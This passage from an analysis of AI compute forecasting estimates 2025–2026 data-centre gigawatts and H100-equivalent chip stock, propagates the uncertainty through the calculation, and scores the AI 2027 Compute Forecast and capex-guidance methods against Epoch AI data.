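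Creative Strategies' 12 GW estimate covers only GPUs. Other chips account for about 5 GW of the 20 GW switched on, which leaves 15 GW for GPUs. The remaining 3 GW gap is within the error of either estimate.

The pace of construction roughly limits how far the total could exceed 20 GW. Arnold counted 23.1 GW of data centres under construction in September 2025. If each takes 12 to 18 months to build, they would add 15 to 23 GW a year, some of it for ordinary computing. For the total to be much above 20 GW, companies would have to put many of the new chips into existing buildings or store them for longer than a quarter.

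### Carrying errors through the calculation

The gigawatt estimate multiplies and divides several uncertain numbers. Suppose the AI share has a typical error of 10%, cost per gigawatt 20% and timing 20%, where "typical" means one standard deviation. If the errors are independent, adding them to get 50% would be too pessimistic, because they are unlikely all to be large and in the same direction. Their squares add instead:

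> combined error = √(0.10² + 0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.30

A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, or about 0.49. Since the inputs multiply, the errors add on a logarithmic scale, and the range becomes a factor:

> e^0.49 ≈ 1.6
>
> 22 GW ÷ 1.6 = 14 GW, and 22 GW × 1.6 = 35 GW

The combined error depends mostly on the largest individual errors. Halving the error in the AI share, from 10% to 5%, reduces the combined error only from 30% to 29%. Halving the error in cost per gigawatt reduces the combined error to 24%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on costs and timing first.

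Errors that share a cause make the range wider. For example, a shortage of electricians and transformers raises construction costs and delays the opening of sites, and both effects reduce the capacity running at year-end. The next table shows the effect of correlation between errors that lower the result, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together.

| Relationship between the errors | Combined error | Factor for a 90% range | Range around 22 GW |
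|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 1.6 | 14–35 GW |
| Cost and timing correlated at 0.5 | 36% | 1.8 | 12–40 GW |
| All three correlated at 0.5 | 41% | 2.0 | 11–44 GW |
| All three correlated at 1 | 50% | 2.3 | 10–51 GW |

The effects of some shared causes cancel out. For example, higher memory prices raise both capital spending guidance and the cost per gigawatt, so they cause little error if the forecaster updates both numbers.

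Adding up several companies reduces the percentage error only modestly. If four equally large companies each had an independent error of 30%, the error in their total would be 15%. But the forecaster uses the same cost per gigawatt and nearly the same AI share for all four, so errors in those figures don't average out. If only the timing errors are independent, they shrink from 20% to 10%, and the combined error is still about 24%.

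The sales data justify a narrower range than the gigawatt calculation alone. A total of 14 GW for the year would be about 16 million H100e, and chip makers had probably delivered 11 million by the end of June. For the total to be that low, sales would have had to fall by more than half after June, but Nvidia's revenue kept rising. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual chips and quarters extend by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. Errors for different chips should partly cancel in a yearly total, so a factor of 1.4 is reasonable. Applying that factor to 28 million H100e gives a range of 20 million to 39 million.

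At the end of 2026, the stock would be about 48 million H100e, 2.4 times the total a year earlier. About 39 million of that would be running.

### Scoring the AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario about the near future of AI, published in April 2025. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027, or by a factor of about 2.25 a year. Dean and Epoch AI use the same rated speed for an H100, so their numbers are comparable.

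Dean based the forecast on chip production and used capex mainly to divide the total among companies. Dean multiplied a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold increase in chip production. Dean expected that factories could make enough processors, but that advanced packaging and fast memory would limit production. The forecast assumed that capacity for both would double each year, less an allowance for more difficult manufacturing.

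| | Dean | Epoch AI's data | Dean's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million | +27% |
| Produced in 2025 | 11 million | 13.3 million | −17% |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | −10% |
| Stock in mid-2026 | 27 million (interpolated) | 31 million | −13% |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | 48 million (central estimate) | −17% |

The forecast has been accurate so far, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean overestimated the starting stock of chips and underestimated its growth, forecasting 2.1-fold growth in 2025 when the stock tripled. Applying Dean's growth rate to the correct starting stock would have given an estimate about 25% too low for the end of that year.

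The score also depends on what Dean meant by "available" compute. If he meant running chips, the figure for the end of 2025 is 16 million and the forecast was 12% too high. Production of 11 million is the cleaner comparison because it refers to chips made in a given year.

Dean's forecasts of spending and electricity were less accurate. The supplement predicted $600 billion of AI data centre spending in 2026, but Epoch AI says spending will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. Companies are therefore spending far more than Dean expected for only slightly more compute. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a 2026 data centre costs about $32,000 per H100e, compared with Dean's figure of $20,000 for total cost of ownership.

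Dean also assumed 750 watts of data centre power per H100e in 2025 and 700 in 2026. Even a B200 needs about 820 watts of IT power per H100e, before cooling and other losses. The forecast of 29 GW for all AI data centres at the end of 2026 is therefore probably much too low, although the chip forecast behind it is close.

Reaching 100 million by the end of 2027 would take another 52 million H100e, about 1.9 times the estimate for 2026. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in its next fiscal year. If all chip makers' revenue grew that much with no gain in computing power per dollar, they would deliver 49 million, bringing the stock to 97 million. With the usual 30% gain, they would deliver 64 million and the stock would reach 112 million. The original forecast still looks about right.

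### Whether guidance improves on a trend

Forecasting from guidance takes much more work than extending a trend, so it should be more accurate. The table compares the two methods for additions in 2025 and 2026. The guidance forecasts multiply the growth in each year's first capex figures by 1.3.

| Method | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, stock grows 2.3× | 8.7 million | 26 million |
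| Last year's growth in the stock repeats | 18 million (3.7×) | 40 million (3×) |
| First capex guidance | 9.0 million | 29 million |
| Outcome | 13.3 million | about 28 million (estimate) |

The long-run rate comes from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's chips since 2019. Dean recorded combined announced budgets of $320 billion for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta in 2025, compared with $226 billion the year before.

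Forecasts based on guidance were only slightly more accurate than the long-run trend in both years. For 2025, both forecasts were about a third too low, because neither included the companies' spending above guidance or the unusually large gain in computing power per dollar. For 2026, both are within about 10% of the current estimate, but that estimate could change by more than the difference between the two forecasts.

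Forecasts that repeated the previous year's growth did much worse and were more than a third too high in both years. Any trend forecast depends heavily on the period chosen. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for all AI chips was growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge after ChatGPT's release. Applying that rate to the stock at the end of 2025 would have given a forecast of 46 million H100e added in 2026. A forecaster had good reason to reject that number based on guidance, because budgets were growing by about 70% and chips would have had to become nearly twice as cost-effective in a single year to reach it.

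A forecaster can improve an estimate based on guidance by adjusting it for each company. Dean did this for 2025, raising the share of the budget spent on AI servers from 55% to 70% for Microsoft and from 33% to 48% for Amazon, with a similar increase for Google and a smaller one for Meta. Dean also assumed that the cost per H100e would fall by about a third as Blackwell arrived. These assumptions implied that the four companies would buy 2.75 times as much computing power as in 2024, close to the 2.7-fold growth that Epoch AI later measured worldwide. Dean's own forecast from chip production was lower, at 2.2 times.

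That result makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the budgets it used were about a fifth too low and an error in some other assumption must have offset this. The forecasts for single companies were less accurate than the total. They implied that Google would own about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Meta 2.7 million, while Epoch AI's later estimates were roughly 5 million and 2.3 million.

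The last two years were a weak test of guidance because spending grew quickly in both, so a forecast based on the trend was also very likely to get the direction right. The two methods would disagree much more if companies stopped increasing their budgets. If spending stayed level and compute per dollar rose 30%, additions would grow from 28 million in 2026 to about 36 million in 2027, while extending the long-run trend would give 62 million. A forecaster who had only the trend would learn of the slowdown from the chip makers' results, several months after the companies had announced their budgets.
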